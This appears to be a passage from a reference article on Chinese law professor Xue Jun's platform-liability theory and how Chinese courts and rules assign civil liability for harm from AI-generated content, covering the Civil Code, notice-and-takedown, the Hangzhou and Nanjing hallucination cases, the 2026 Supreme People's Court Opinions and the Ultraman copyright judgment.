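# Xue Jun (薛军) on Civil Liability for Harm from AI-Generated Content

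## Xue Jun and the Chinese rules on online liability

Xue Jun (薛军) is a law professor at Peking University who works on civil law and e-commerce law and advised China's legislature on its E-Commerce Law. He has written about how much of the loss a company should bear when someone uses its online service to harm a third person. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has reopened the question because the company now also runs the system that generates the harmful content.

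Suppose a user asks an image service for a picture of a named cartoon hero, and the service returns one that closely resembles a character whose owner never licensed it. The owner could sue the user, but the user may be anonymous or have no money. The owner could also sue the company that offers the service or, if different, the firm that trained the underlying model. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case of this kind over the Japanese character Ultraman (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026).

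The choice of defendant matters because Chinese law treats a company that publishes its own content differently from one that hosts other people's. A publisher is responsible for what it publishes, while a video site usually owes damages for a user's upload only if it knew or should have known of the infringement or failed to act after a complaint. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, give AI providers the responsibilities of a content producer, but a claim for damages still rests on the Civil Code, which has no tort article specific to AI.

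### Career and writings

Xue earned his first law degree in 1996 and then worked for a year at the intermediate court in Nantong, Jiangsu province. He was a visiting scholar in Pisa in 2001, and in 2005 he earned his doctorate at the University of Rome Tor Vergata and joined Peking University, according to Peking University Law School's *Professor Xue Jun,Civil and Commercial Law* (2014). That profile lists his fields as civil, commercial, comparative and Roman law. Peking University's *电子商务法专业方向* (2024), a brochure for the university's e-commerce law programme, adds e-commerce law. It also lists him as vice dean of the law school and director of its E-Commerce Law Research Center, which works with government departments and internet companies.

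Work on the E-Commerce Law began at the end of 2013 under the Finance and Economics Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Xue took part in the early research, and the committee engaged him as an expert adviser. He describes this role in *中国の電子商取引立法における主要課題* (2018), an article on the main disputes over the bill. It began as a talk at the University of Tokyo in January 2017, and the journal *Soft Law Research* published it in Japanese translation. Tongji University's profile page, *XUE Jun*, also lists the advisory post.

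In *中国民法典编纂*, an article on how China should compile its Civil Code, Xue argued that the code should gather and restate existing law, with specific rules that judges can use. He warned against breaking up the established framework to make the system neater.

Both are academic articles, and neither deals with AI. His profile on Peking University's AI website, *Jun Xue*, lists no work on the subject either. Xue developed his theory of platform liability for shopping sites and similar intermediaries, and it does not commit him to a view on who should be liable for the cartoon picture.

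### Fault, presumed fault and defective products

The rules on compensation are in Book Seven of the Civil Code. The National People's Congress adopted the Code on 28 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021 (China Justice Observer, *Civil Code of China*, 2020). Three articles set out the possible standards.

Article 1165 sets the default rule, which is fault liability. A person who intentionally or negligently infringes another's civil rights and causes damage must compensate for it, and the claimant has to prove the fault. The owner of the cartoon hero would have to show, for instance, that the company knew its service reproduced the character and did nothing. The article's second paragraph allows for presumed fault, where the defendant is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. Courts may presume fault only where a statute provides for it, as China's Personal Information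 Protection Law does for companies whose handling of personal data causes harm.

Under Article 1166, a defendant is liable regardless of fault, but only where a statute provides for it. One such provision, Article 1202, makes producers liable for damage caused by defects in their products. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 1202 fits a self-driving car that fails to brake fairly well, but it fits a picture on a screen much less well. According to Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), the Supreme People's Court confirmed in September 2026 that fault-based liability is the default in AI disputes.

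All this concerns damages. A claimant who only wants the infringement to stop has less to prove, as Li (2025) explains in *《民法典》第1194条(网络侵权的一般规定)评注*, a commentary on the Code's general article on online infringement. According to Li, a claim for damages requires an infringing act committed through the network by a user or provider, a violated right, fault, damage and causation. An order to stop the infringement does not require fault or damage. The owner of the character may therefore obtain such an order against a company that was not careless, but fail to recover any money from it.

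### How an ordinary takedown works

Articles 1194 to 1197 apply these general standards to the internet. Under Article 1194, users and network service providers (the Code's term for hosts, platforms and other online intermediaries) are each liable for infringements they commit themselves. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules on the online distribution of works, *最高人民法院关于审理侵害信息网络传播权民事纠纷案件适用法律若干问题的规定* (2020), a provider directly infringes copyright if it puts a work online without permission, for example by uploading it to a server. The same applies if it divides that task with someone else.

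The remaining three articles deal with infringements by users. For example, a film studio might find that a user has uploaded one of its films to a video site.

1. The studio sends the site a notice, with preliminary evidence of the infringement and the studio's real identity.
2. The site must promptly forward the notice to the uploader. It must also take necessary measures, such as deleting the film, blocking it or disabling the link, in keeping with the evidence and the type of service it runs.
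3. If the uploader has a licence, or some other answer, the uploader can send back a declaration of non-infringement, also with preliminary evidence and a real identity.
4. The site passes the declaration to the studio and tells it that it may complain to the authorities or go to court.
5. If the site hears of no complaint or lawsuit within a reasonable time after the declaration reaches the studio, it must promptly lift the measures.

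A site that does too little after step 1 becomes jointly liable with the uploader, but only for the further harm. If 10,000 people watched the film before the notice and 50,000 watched it afterwards because the site failed to act, the site shares liability for the loss from the later 50,000 viewings. A studio that sends a wrongful notice must compensate the user or the site for the damage it causes. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), one reason to let users respond is that a block aimed at one person may also affect someone else with the same name.

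Under Article 1197, a site is jointly liable with a user, even without notice, if it knows or should know that the user is infringing someone's rights through its service and does not take necessary measures. Wang (2025), in *《民法典》第1195条("通知—删除"规则)评注*, a commentary on the notice rule, treats that rule as a special case of Article 1197. Wang also reads "necessary measures" as wider than deletion, blocking and disabling links. This matters for an AI image generator, which may hold no posted file to delete and could produce a similar picture a minute later.

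The procedure derives from the American safe harbour, which protects an intermediary from damages if it did not know of an infringement and acted once notified. In *網路侵權中通知移除制度的檢視與完善*, a review of the Chinese procedure after sixteen years of operation, Xu argues that a rule exempting intermediaries from liability in the United States has become a ground for imposing liability in China. Xu also says the Chinese rule extends beyond copyright to every right that holds against the world at large, including personal rights such as reputation.

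Xu also found that courts awarded such low damages that many sites preferred to leave material up and pay if they lost, even though the liability on paper is heavy enough to push them to remove material whenever in doubt. Xu was describing the system before the Civil Code, so the finding may be out of date, but it is a useful caution against judging the articles by their wording alone.

### Xue's theory of platform liability

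Xue's 2018 article also predates the Code. In it he discusses Article 36 of the 2009 Tort Liability Law, from which the Code's network articles derive, and the draft E-Commerce Law, which legislators first debated in December 2016. He explains that the safe harbour depends on distinguishing internet content providers, which supply material, from internet service providers, which carry other people's material. Only a service provider is protected. It has no duty to check material in advance, but it must delete material when a rights holder makes a valid complaint, and it is liable for any additional loss if it delays.

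Xue mainly objects that lawyers put platforms in the second category too readily. If a platform only passes information between buyer and seller, he accepts that it is a kind of data-matching company and that the safe harbour is reasonable. But many platforms also recommend goods, sell advertising and take a commission on each sale. In his view, a company that does all this is plainly no longer a pure network service provider, and its liability should follow from the role it actually plays.

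He reasons the same way about ride-hailing. A company that owns the cars and employs the drivers is running a taxi business, even if passengers order rides through an app. If the drivers own their cars and drive for a living, they are the traders and the company is a third-party platform. Someone who occasionally shares a trip and splits the petrol cost is not a trader. Xue argues that legal rules should depend on the particular legal relationship rather than the business model, since one company may have several kinds of relationship at once and business models keep changing.

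This explains why he defended a narrow definition of "third-party platform" against critics who thought the draft left out too many companies. A company outside the definition is still subject to the law, and courts are more likely to treat it as a participant in the transaction, so it can no longer argue that it was only a bystander. Xue thought this the better policy because it protects the people who deal with such companies. The article gives grounds for refusing a company the safe harbour, but no way to measure how much care an advertiser or a company that takes a commission then owes.

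Xue still wanted companies that do qualify as platforms to have real duties. He said the largest had become quasi-public enterprises, and he compared a platform to the operator of premises open to the public, who must keep visitors reasonably safe. He therefore thought a platform should monitor the goods and services on offer, but only within its powers of management and control. He also thought it should know who its traders are. He cited a rule of Chinese consumer law under which a platform that cannot give a wronged consumer the seller's real name, address and working contact details must pay the consumer itself, and may then recover the money from the seller.

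The most disputed point was how much a platform must know before it becomes liable. Article 36 of the 2009 law made a provider liable if it "knew" of an infringement and did nothing. Some scholars took this to mean actual knowledge. Others included what the provider should have known, which amounts to a duty of care, but disagreed on whether ordinary negligence was enough or gross negligence was required. According to Xue, the courts considered the kind of right at stake and in some cases adjusted the duty to the platform's size and technical means. The view that actual knowledge was required was becoming a minority one when the draft E-Commerce Law revived it. Xue reports that the draft was widely criticized because many people thought such a strict test would give platforms little reason to build systems for detecting and preventing infringement. The legislature accepted the criticism,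 and the E-Commerce Law adopted in August 2018 covers what a platform should have known, as does Article 1197 of the Code.

Xue was also uneasy about the draft's notice procedure. He compared the platform to a volleyball setter, who only passes the ball on, because it forwarded the notice and then the reply without judging the merits, and was free of liability. Supporters said that a company cannot decide authoritatively whether a seller infringes a patent or a trade mark, so a court or government office should. Critics answered that a seller could keep trading just by declaring its innocence, while the victim's losses grew during a long lawsuit. The Code partly addresses this complaint by keeping the measures in place for a reasonable time after the reply, whereas the draft required the platform to lift them promptly.

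His own proposal was to focus less on forwarding notices and more on payment. Platforms could set up liability insurance funds that compensate rights holders first, or give guarantees against liability. He gives the idea only one sentence and does not say who would contribute or what would trigger a payment.

A reader could apply Xue's test to the cartoon picture by asking what the company did besides pass information along. It composed the image, which is more than recommending one. When a shopping site recommends goods and takes a commission, a separate seller still supplies them and is the first to be held liable. A ride-hailing company with its own cars and drivers supplies the rides itself, and Xue treats it like any other taxi firm. Like the taxi firm, the image service produces what it delivers, but it does so in response to a user's prompt, which may have been innocent.

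## Whether an AI provider is a content producer or a platform

The company behind the cartoon picture made the image at a user's request, so it could be seen as both a content producer and a platform. China's 2020 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem define a content producer as anyone who makes, copies or publishes online content, and a platform as a company whose service disseminates it. According to the law firm Zhong Lun (2024), a producer must not make illegal material and must guard against objectionable material, such as content that incites regional discrimination. A platform must manage accounts, review posts and comments, patrol its pages and deal with rumours. Zhong Lun puts ChatGPT in both roles and concludes that it needs both sets of measures.

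Xue argues that liability should follow a company's actual role. His articles do not classify AI providers as content producers or platforms, but this argument is a useful test of other Chinese scholars' answers.

The classification can change how much a company pays. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells 200 users that a named accountant has a conviction for fraud. The accountant complains, but the company does nothing, so 40 more users get the same answer. If the company counts as a content producer and was careless in letting the chatbot make the statement, it owes compensation for the harm from all 240 answers. If it counts as a platform and had no earlier reason to know about the statement, it owes compensation only for the harm from the last 40. A producer is still liable only if it was at fault, but it cannot argue that the statement was somebody else's and that it was entitled to wait for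 a complaint.

### From the April 2023 draft to Article 9

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 5 made anyone who used generative AI to offer chat, text, images or sound responsible as the producer of the generated content. It expressly covered companies that only supplied a programming interface for others to use. The draft also required output to be true and accurate and gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop prohibited content from reappearing.

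Seven government departments issued the final, milder text in July 2023. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn from a draft that strongly emphasized control to rules that took more account of innovation. Cai (2023), a lawyer at Zhong Lun who compared the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, also found the final obligations more restrained. The three-month deadline disappeared, and the duty to ensure accuracy became a duty to take effective measures to improve it.

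Article 9 of the Interim Measures kept the word "producer" but changed the wording around it. Providers must now bear the responsibility of "online information content producers" in accordance with law and carry out their information security duties. They must also sign a service agreement with registered users that sets out each side's rights and obligations.

A claimant could have read the draft as declaring that anything the model generated was the company's own statement. The final wording refers more clearly to an existing regulatory category, whose duties are mostly in the 2020 Provisions. Those duties concern matters such as national security and vulgar content, and were not written to address the accountant's claim. On this reading, Article 9 identifies whom the regulator should hold responsible for prohibited material, but leaves open who committed a tort. The claimant's one good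 reply is that the departments could have called providers platforms and chose not to.

The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which also counts against using Article 9 to decide a claim for damages. Under China's Legislation Law, only statutes may set the basic institutions of civil law, and a department may not add to anyone's duties without a basis in a statute or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2009 rules on citing legislation, judges are to base civil judgments on statutes and judicial interpretations. A departmental rule can support a judge's reasoning but cannot be the legal basis of the award. The penalties in the Interim Measures are also administrative, such as warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service. A commentary in China Daily (2023) had already described the April draft as potential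 public law.

The regulatory duties may still matter as evidence of what a careful company would do. China's rules on deep synthesis, a category that includes AI-generated text and images, require providers to review what users enter and what the system produces, by technical or manual means. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the usual position of a host, which has no general duty to check material in advance. A company that never set up this review would find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

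### Notice when nothing is hosted

The Civil Code's notice procedure depends on the complainant being able to identify where the content is. A film studio can give a video site the address of the infringing upload, but the chatbot's statement about the accountant has no public address, and the next user who asks may get a different answer.

Xu Wei (2024), of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, argues in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用* that chat records and screenshots can identify the content well enough. Xu also thinks that someone other than the rights holder can give notice. That would help the accountant, who may never see the conversations, because a client who saw one could report it. A screenshot is weaker evidence than a link because it is easy to fake and shows only that an answer appeared once. But the company can check it against its own logs or enter the same prompt again.

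Removal is harder because deleting one conversation leaves the model unchanged, so Xu Wei thinks the main necessary measure changes from dealing with a past infringement to preventing the next one. A platform would normally warn the uploader, but an AI provider would warn its users and could restrict or suspend those who induced the harmful output. Measures that require security from an alleged infringer do not apply in Xu Wei's scheme.

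A company has several ways to stop a repeat:

- It can block certain prompts. This is quick, but a user can describe the cartoon hero without naming him, and a block on the name also stops someone who wants to discuss the character's history.
- It can filter the output, for instance by comparing each new picture with the protected character before showing it. This catches indirect descriptions, but the company must decide how close a resemblance is too close.
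- It can retrain or adjust the model. This reaches the source of the problem, but it costs more and may affect unrelated answers. A company that rents another firm's model may have no power to do it.

Xiong Qi (2025), a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, would count changing the model's parameters as a necessary measure when a particular prompt consistently reproduces infringing content, as proposed in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*. This would cover a prompt that returns the protected character almost every time, but not one that does so once in several thousand attempts. Xiong would also have the company, after receiving a valid notice, label the parts of the output that come from another person's work.

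Xu Wei instead limits the duty according to the company's business model and the state of the technology, and says it must expire after a certain time. The time limit is useful in practice because a permanent block on the accountant's name would also suppress true statements about the accountant.

None of this helps the people who have already read the false answer. In a later article on damages, *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (2025) suggests that the company send a correction to users who received the content, or open a page for corrections. Xu Wei also answers the objection that a private chat is not a publication. The article counts a chatbot's disclosure of someone's private information as public even though only one user sees each reply, because anyone could have asked the same question. How often the chatbot gave the answer affects the size of the loss, but not whether there was one.

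Article 14 of the Interim Measures imposes a parallel duty towards the regulator. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If it discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activity, it must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service, and it must also keep records and report the matter. These duties arise on discovery, even if the victim has not complained. Article 15 separately requires providers to offer a convenient channel for complaints and to handle them promptly. Although Article 9 uses the word "producer", the duties in Article 14 resemble those of a platform more than those of an author.

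A chatbot's reply also has no uploader who could answer the notice with a declaration of non-infringement. Xu Wei does not think this is enough reason to reject the notice rule, and the victim's need for a quick remedy is no smaller. But the lack of an uploader removes a safeguard. If a politician complains about a true but embarrassing answer, nobody except the company is likely to defend it, and the company may find it cheaper to block the subject. Xue's comparison of a platform to a volleyball setter does not fit here, because the company has no uploader to pass the complaint to and must judge it itself.

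### Dual status, direct application and analogy

Yang Xianbin, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, treats the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024). Yang argues that this dual role gives the provider a duty to keep others safe, which includes reviewing content. A provider that breaches this duty would normally bear supplementary liability, meaning it pays only after the main wrongdoer and only in proportion to its own fault.

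Suppose a user deliberately generates a defamatory video and causes a loss of 100,000 yuan, but can pay only 30,000. If the court sets the company's share at 40,000, the victim receives 70,000, and the company may try to recover its 40,000 from the user. If the company knew or should have known about the infringement, Yang would make it jointly liable, so the victim could demand the full 100,000 from it. In serious cases Yang would also allow punitive damages. Where unlawful source material or an unlawful prompt led to the output and the user then spread it, Yang would in some cases bar the company from recovering from the user, because the company had failed in its double duty of review.

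This is close to Xue's comparison between a platform and the operator of premises open to the public. The Civil Code applies supplementary liability to such operators when a third person injures a visitor. Xue tied the duty to the platform's powers of control, and an AI company controls its model more closely than a shopping site controls its sellers. But supplementary liability requires a main wrongdoer, and the accountant's case has none because the user asked an innocent question. Yang's ordinary rule also gives little effect to the "producer" half of the dual status, since a true producer would be primarily liable for what it made.

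Xu Wei and Xiong both keep the notice rule but disagree about how it applies to AI. Xu Wei argues that it applies directly because it imposes liability rather than granting an exemption. If it were an exemption for hosts, an AI company would first have to show that it deserved the same treatment. As a liability rule, it can apply to a company that received a proper notice, could have acted and did not. Complying with notices therefore does not clear the company of liability for everything that happened earlier. Xu Wei's article on damages treats generating infringing content as a possible wrong in itself, and failure to act after notice as an extension of that wrong.

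The Code's wording makes it hard to apply directly. Article 1195 begins with a network user who commits an infringement through a network service, which describes the person who made the defamatory video but not the user who innocently asked about the accountant.

Xiong avoids the difficulty by using analogy. Xiong says the rules blur the line between providing content and providing a service, which leaves courts unsure which law to apply. Chinese and foreign courts have usually dealt with new kinds of online service by extending the copyright rules for companies that store users' files. Xiong would extend those rules to AI platforms too and keep them classed as network service providers, while accepting that they differ from storage and search services in where the content comes from, how it is produced and how people use it.

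Those differences are substantial, and Xue's complaint that lawyers too readily class companies as intermediaries applies with some force to Xiong's solution. The best reason for the analogy is a practical one given by the Supreme People's Court official Zhou Jiahai, who has argued that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check every output in advance, but can act once notified (程, 2026, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*). The court's 2026 Opinions apply the notice rule "by reference" to AI output that harms personality rights (People's Court Daily, 2026, *以人为本智能向善*). This approach is closer to Xiong's method than to Xu Wei's.

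Zhou's argument explains why a company should not have to catch everything beforehand, but not why it should be free of liability for errors it could easily have prevented, such as a picture of a famous character that appears whenever a user types the character's name. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024), in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*, address this by proposing a new safe harbour for AI and copyright, with conditions that apply before any complaint. At the output stage, a company would have to handle complaints, remove duplicate works from its data and reduce overfitting, which makes a model reproduce its training examples too closely. It would also have to counter users who try to provoke infringing output, and filter works at a rights holder's request. Protection would therefore depend on the company's own precautions, whereas Xiong's analogy extends a protection designed for storage services.

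A single label may also not fit everything one company does. Many image services have a public gallery where users post the pictures they have generated. The company hosts these pictures, and the ordinary takedown procedure works because there is a file to delete and a user who can reply. When the same company generates a picture, it has a different relationship with the person harmed. If a company can have several legal relationships at once, as Xue argues, a court would assess the hosting and the generating separately, even if both involve the same picture.

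## Which standard of fault applies to AI providers

When a court considers the generation of content separately, it must decide how careful the AI provider should have been and who must prove whether it met that standard. Chinese courts have applied fault liability, first in individual cases and, since September 2026, under guidance from the Supreme People's Court. Fault liability still leaves room for disagreement, and courts in Hangzhou and Nanjing reached opposite results in cases involving invented facts.

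Xue does not choose a fault standard for AI in his 2018 article, and no later statement by him on the question has been found. His writing on platforms is still relevant, particularly his view that a platform's duties should extend as far as its powers of control.

### One false statement under three standards

Suppose the chatbot tells a client about the accountant's invented fraud conviction, and the client cancels a contract worth 80,000 yuan.

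| Standard | What the accountant must prove | What the company must prove to avoid paying | Who bears the loss if nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The false statement, the harm, the causal link and the company's carelessness | Nothing, unless the accountant produces evidence of carelessness | The accountant |
| Presumed fault | The false statement, the harm and the causal link | That it took reasonable care | The accountant |
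| No-fault liability for products | A defect in a product, the harm and the causal link | A defence that the statute allows; reasonable care is not enough | The company |

Under both ordinary and presumed fault, the accountant bears the loss if the company was careful. The two standards differ when evidence is missing. Suppose ten people have similar claims and the company was careless in six of the cases, but only two of those six people can prove it. Under ordinary fault, only those two recover. Under presumed fault, all six recover, as do any of the other four in whose cases the company cannot document its precautions.

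Under no-fault liability all ten might recover, but each would have to show a defect. Every chatbot makes some mistakes, so a court would have to decide how many mistakes make one defective, which is close to asking how much care the company should have taken.

### The case for each standard

Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Supreme People's Court chose ordinary fault because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. This reason will weaken as the industry matures. Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, gives a more lasting one in Legal Daily: generative AI mainly produces information and, unlike a self-driving car, does not directly cause bodily injury.

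In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. Wu prefers fault because it lets a court examine what each party did. Making a company pay for every false statement about a named person could also lead it to refuse to discuss people at all, and users would then lose true answers about, for example, a politician's criminal conviction.

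The main argument for presumed fault is that the company holds the evidence. The accountant cannot see the training records or the filters, or find out whether engineers had already noticed the problem. Zhu (2026), in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information*, would presume fault where a claim involves a personal information handler and require the claimant to prove it in other cases. The Personal Information Protection Law defines a handler as anyone who decides independently why and how to process personal information.

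The standard of fault depends largely on how broadly courts read that definition. If inventing a conviction for a real person counts as handling personal information, presumed fault would cover most false statements about living people. Ordinary fault would still apply to other claims, such as one by a business that a chatbot wrongly describes as bankrupt. A provider could argue that it holds no file on the accountant and that its model composed the sentence from patterns in text. But this argument is weaker if the service looks the person up online before answering, because it then collects and combines information about them.

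The 2026 Opinions narrow the practical gap between the two fault standards. Sun explains in Legal Daily that a court may gather or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain, and may presume that the other side's claim is true if a company withholds electronic data without good reason. This helps the accountant when the company hides records it has, but much less when the company never tested how its chatbot answers questions about people, because there may be nothing to hand over. Under presumed fault, the company would bear the consequences of that lack of evidence.

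The best argument for no-fault liability is that the accountant never used the chatbot and could not have avoided the harm, while the company earns money from the service and can spread the cost of occasional errors across all its customers. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a 2024 article on reforming product liability for AI, argues that a product need not be a physical object and that AI output could qualify, which would remove one obstacle to no-fault liability. It also proposes that courts presume causation in some circumstances. But it distinguishes AI products from AI services case by case, so it does not treat every chatbot answer as a product.

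Xue's 2018 proposal for platform liability insurance funds suggests another way to deal with losses that weren't caused by carelessness. A fund could compensate the accountant without a finding that the company was at fault. However, Xue's proposal was meant for online platforms and rights holders, and an AI fund would need a way to check claims based on conversations that only one user saw.

### The Hangzhou ruling on a wrong campus

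On 29 June 2025, a user asked a chatbot app about applying to a university and received inaccurate information about one of its campuses. The user objected, but the app repeated that the campus existed and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. When the user supplied admissions information from the university's website, the app acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did so, claiming 9,999 yuan.

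The court first held that the AI's promise did not oblige the company to pay. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a binding declaration, and the court did not treat it as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company therefore had not promised anything. This reasoning fits a general chatbot that generates an unplanned offer, but it would be harder to accept if a company had set up a bot to negotiate refunds.

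That left the claim in tort. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court classed the generated content as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show fault and harm. The court said a provider must strictly review for toxic, harmful and other information that the law prohibits, but no rule expressly requires it to guarantee the accuracy of ordinary information. Workers' Daily reports that checking every answer for accuracy was also beyond existing technology.

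The company had taken enough precautions to avoid liability. It had used technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy and had warned users that answers might be wrong, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, but Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026, when Chinese newspapers also reported it. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

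A warning is a reasonable precaution when someone asks about a campus, because the person who reads it can check the university's website. It protects the accountant much less, because the client is the one who reads the warning and the accountant suffers if the client ignores it. Relying on common industry measures also requires some caution, since a whole industry can neglect an inexpensive safeguard.

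### The Nanjing ruling on a false conviction

The Nanjing case is much closer to the accountant's. In late September 2024, a lawyer named Li Xiaoliang searched for himself on Baidu, the Chinese search company. Its "AI smart answer" feature displayed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe with an invented claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. He sent a formal letter and complained to the company, then sued for deletion, a public apology and more than 450,000 yuan.

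According to Legal Daily, Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that a neutral technical provider should not be liable for them. The court in Nanjing's Jiangbei New Area rejected this defence, held that Baidu had infringed the lawyer's right to reputation, and ordered a written apology. It did not order deletion because Baidu had removed the answer before the hearing, and it awarded no money because the lawyer had not proved his losses. The press reported in June 2026 that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had upheld the judgment.

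The court's main reason was that the feature went beyond traditional search. Baidu had combined text with a photograph and displayed the result publicly, so it was producing content and owed a higher duty to review it and control the risks, according to People's Court Daily. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, reads the judgment as tying fault to control. On this reading, Baidu should have foreseen that answers about criminal records could ruin someone's reputation, though not necessarily this particular falsehood, and should have prepared filters, fact checks and a way to correct mistakes quickly.

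The type of statement explains the different outcomes in the Hangzhou and Nanjing cases better than the companies' control over their models does. Commentators in Workers' Daily also use control to explain the difference, but the Hangzhou company ran its own model and had considerable control over it too. An invented conviction attached to a real person's photograph is a more serious and more predictable danger than a mistake about a campus, and a company can apply stricter checks to questions about crime without checking every answer.

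The lawyer's complaints make the case harder to use as a precedent, because a company that ignores a detailed complaint is careless even if its original safeguards were good. The reported reasoning relies mainly on Baidu's role as a producer, which suggests that Baidu could have been liable without any complaint. But the court did not have to decide whether Baidu would have been liable if it had corrected the answer within an hour.

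The court ordered a mild remedy, taking into account that AI was still at an early stage, that Baidu had repaired the error, and that the lawyer had not proved any loss. The lack of proof is enough to refuse compensation for lost business. The stage of the technology is relevant to whether Baidu was careless, but it does not reduce the lawyer's loss. Xu Wei would also keep damages low, because a provider's fault at the generation stage is negligence and private chats usually reach few people. Xu Wei would normally exclude damages for mental distress and prefers a correction to an apology, so the Nanjing remedy matches that view only on money.

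### Part 2 of the 2026 Opinions

The Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions three months later. Part 2 (Articles 3 to 11) covers harm caused with AI. Article 3 makes ordinary fault the default unless a statute provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. Courts could therefore still adopt Zhu's proposal under the Opinions if they accept that the Personal Information Protection Law applies to the false statement.

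Article 3 also lists what a court should consider when it judges fault:

- the setting in which someone uses the AI, how autonomous and transparent the system is, and how serious and widespread the harm could be
- what the developer or provider did to prevent infringement, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm, where the user committed the infringement with AI

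For the accountant, the first two matter most. False criminal records are an obvious risk, and a company could make its chatbot check a reliable source or decline to answer. The client who asked an ordinary question did nothing wrong. Sun adds in Legal Daily that medical and financial uses call for greater care, but that liability still depends on fault.

Article 7 makes a generative AI provider liable for the damage caused if automatically generated content infringes someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights and the provider does not promptly stop generating it after the victim gives notice. The notice needs the same evidence and identification as an ordinary takedown notice, but no web address.

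The words "damage caused" are ambiguous. In the earlier example, they could cover all 240 false answers or only the 40 that came after the complaint. The Code limits liability to further harm, but Article 7 does not repeat that limit for hallucinations. The narrow reading is still more natural, since the liability arises from a failure to act on the notice. But the accountant could also rely on Article 3 to argue that the company was careless from the start. The lawyer in Nanjing successfully argued carelessness before the Opinions existed.

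Article 7 treats malicious prompting separately. If a user feeds a chatbot false accusations about a former business partner until it writes a convincing news report, the user is liable for the harm. If the partner notifies the company and the company fails to stop the output or block the prompts, the partner can sue both the user and the company under the Code's notice rule. A company that acts promptly has a good defence under that rule, even though its model wrote the report.

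The court has left room for holding providers liable even if no one has notified them of an infringement. Members of its adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, insisted that companies cannot take profits and avoid responsibility. According to People's Court Daily, they would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Code, which covers providers that knew or should have known of a user's infringement, to a company that ignores an obvious infringement. Article 1197 would work against the malicious user's chatbot provider, but it fits the accountant's case poorly because the user there was innocent.

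Other articles in Part 2 protect people's faces and voices from unauthorised imitation, prohibit using AI to uncover private information, and allow some training on personal information that is already public. 程 notes that under Article 8, a victim who can show that delay would cause irreparable harm may ask for an order to stop the conduct immediately. Courts decide whether an AI product such as a self-driving car is defective by considering its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had.

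Zhao explains that the Opinions, as a judicial policy document, guide judges in applying existing law but do not create new law. Lower courts will probably still follow them.

The Opinions stress control, as Xue does in his view of platform duties, but their way of classifying the company differs from his. The drafters justified extending the safe harbour to AI by arguing that infringement through generative AI closely resembles ordinary online infringement, including in the parties involved. Xue would have a court look first at what the company does in the particular relationship. The Nanjing court started from Baidu's part in producing the answer, so its reasoning is closer to Xue's in that respect than Article 7 is.

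## The Ultraman judgment and later copyright cases

Article 7 of the 2026 Opinions covers reputation, privacy and other personality rights, so the owner of the cartoon hero's copyright cannot rely on it. A separate article covers copyright. Before the Supreme People's Court wrote that article, lower courts in Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai had already ruled on AI services that could generate protected characters from short prompts. The AI company lost in Guangzhou and Hangzhou, but the Shanghai court held a user liable and cleared the AI company.

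Xue is not known to have published any comment on these judgments or any other AI case, so applying his platform theory to them is an inference rather than his own view.

### The Guangzhou judgment

Ultraman is a Japanese superhero whose copyright belongs to Tsuburaya Productions. Tse (2024) explains in *Generative artificial intelligence services infringed rights of reproduction and adaptation* that Tsuburaya gave a Shanghai company, SCLA, an exclusive licence to copy and adapt the character in China, including the right to enforce the copyright. SCLA sued the operator of a website that had a chatbot and a paid image generator. The court called the website "Tab" to conceal its identity.

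SCLA had tested the site. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), the prompt "Ultraman" produced pictures identical to SCLA's own, and "Ultraman with long hair" produced the same figure with hair added. Tab passed users' prompts to another firm's model and displayed the pictures it returned.

The Guangzhou Internet Court gave judgment on 8 February 2024. Ultraman is famous and easy to find on Chinese video sites, so the court accepted that the company could have had access to the character. After comparing the pictures, it held that the close copies infringed the right of reproduction and that those mixing Ultraman's features with new ones infringed the right of adaptation. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* notes that SCLA had also relied on the right to distribute works online, but the court saw no need to assess the same conduct twice.

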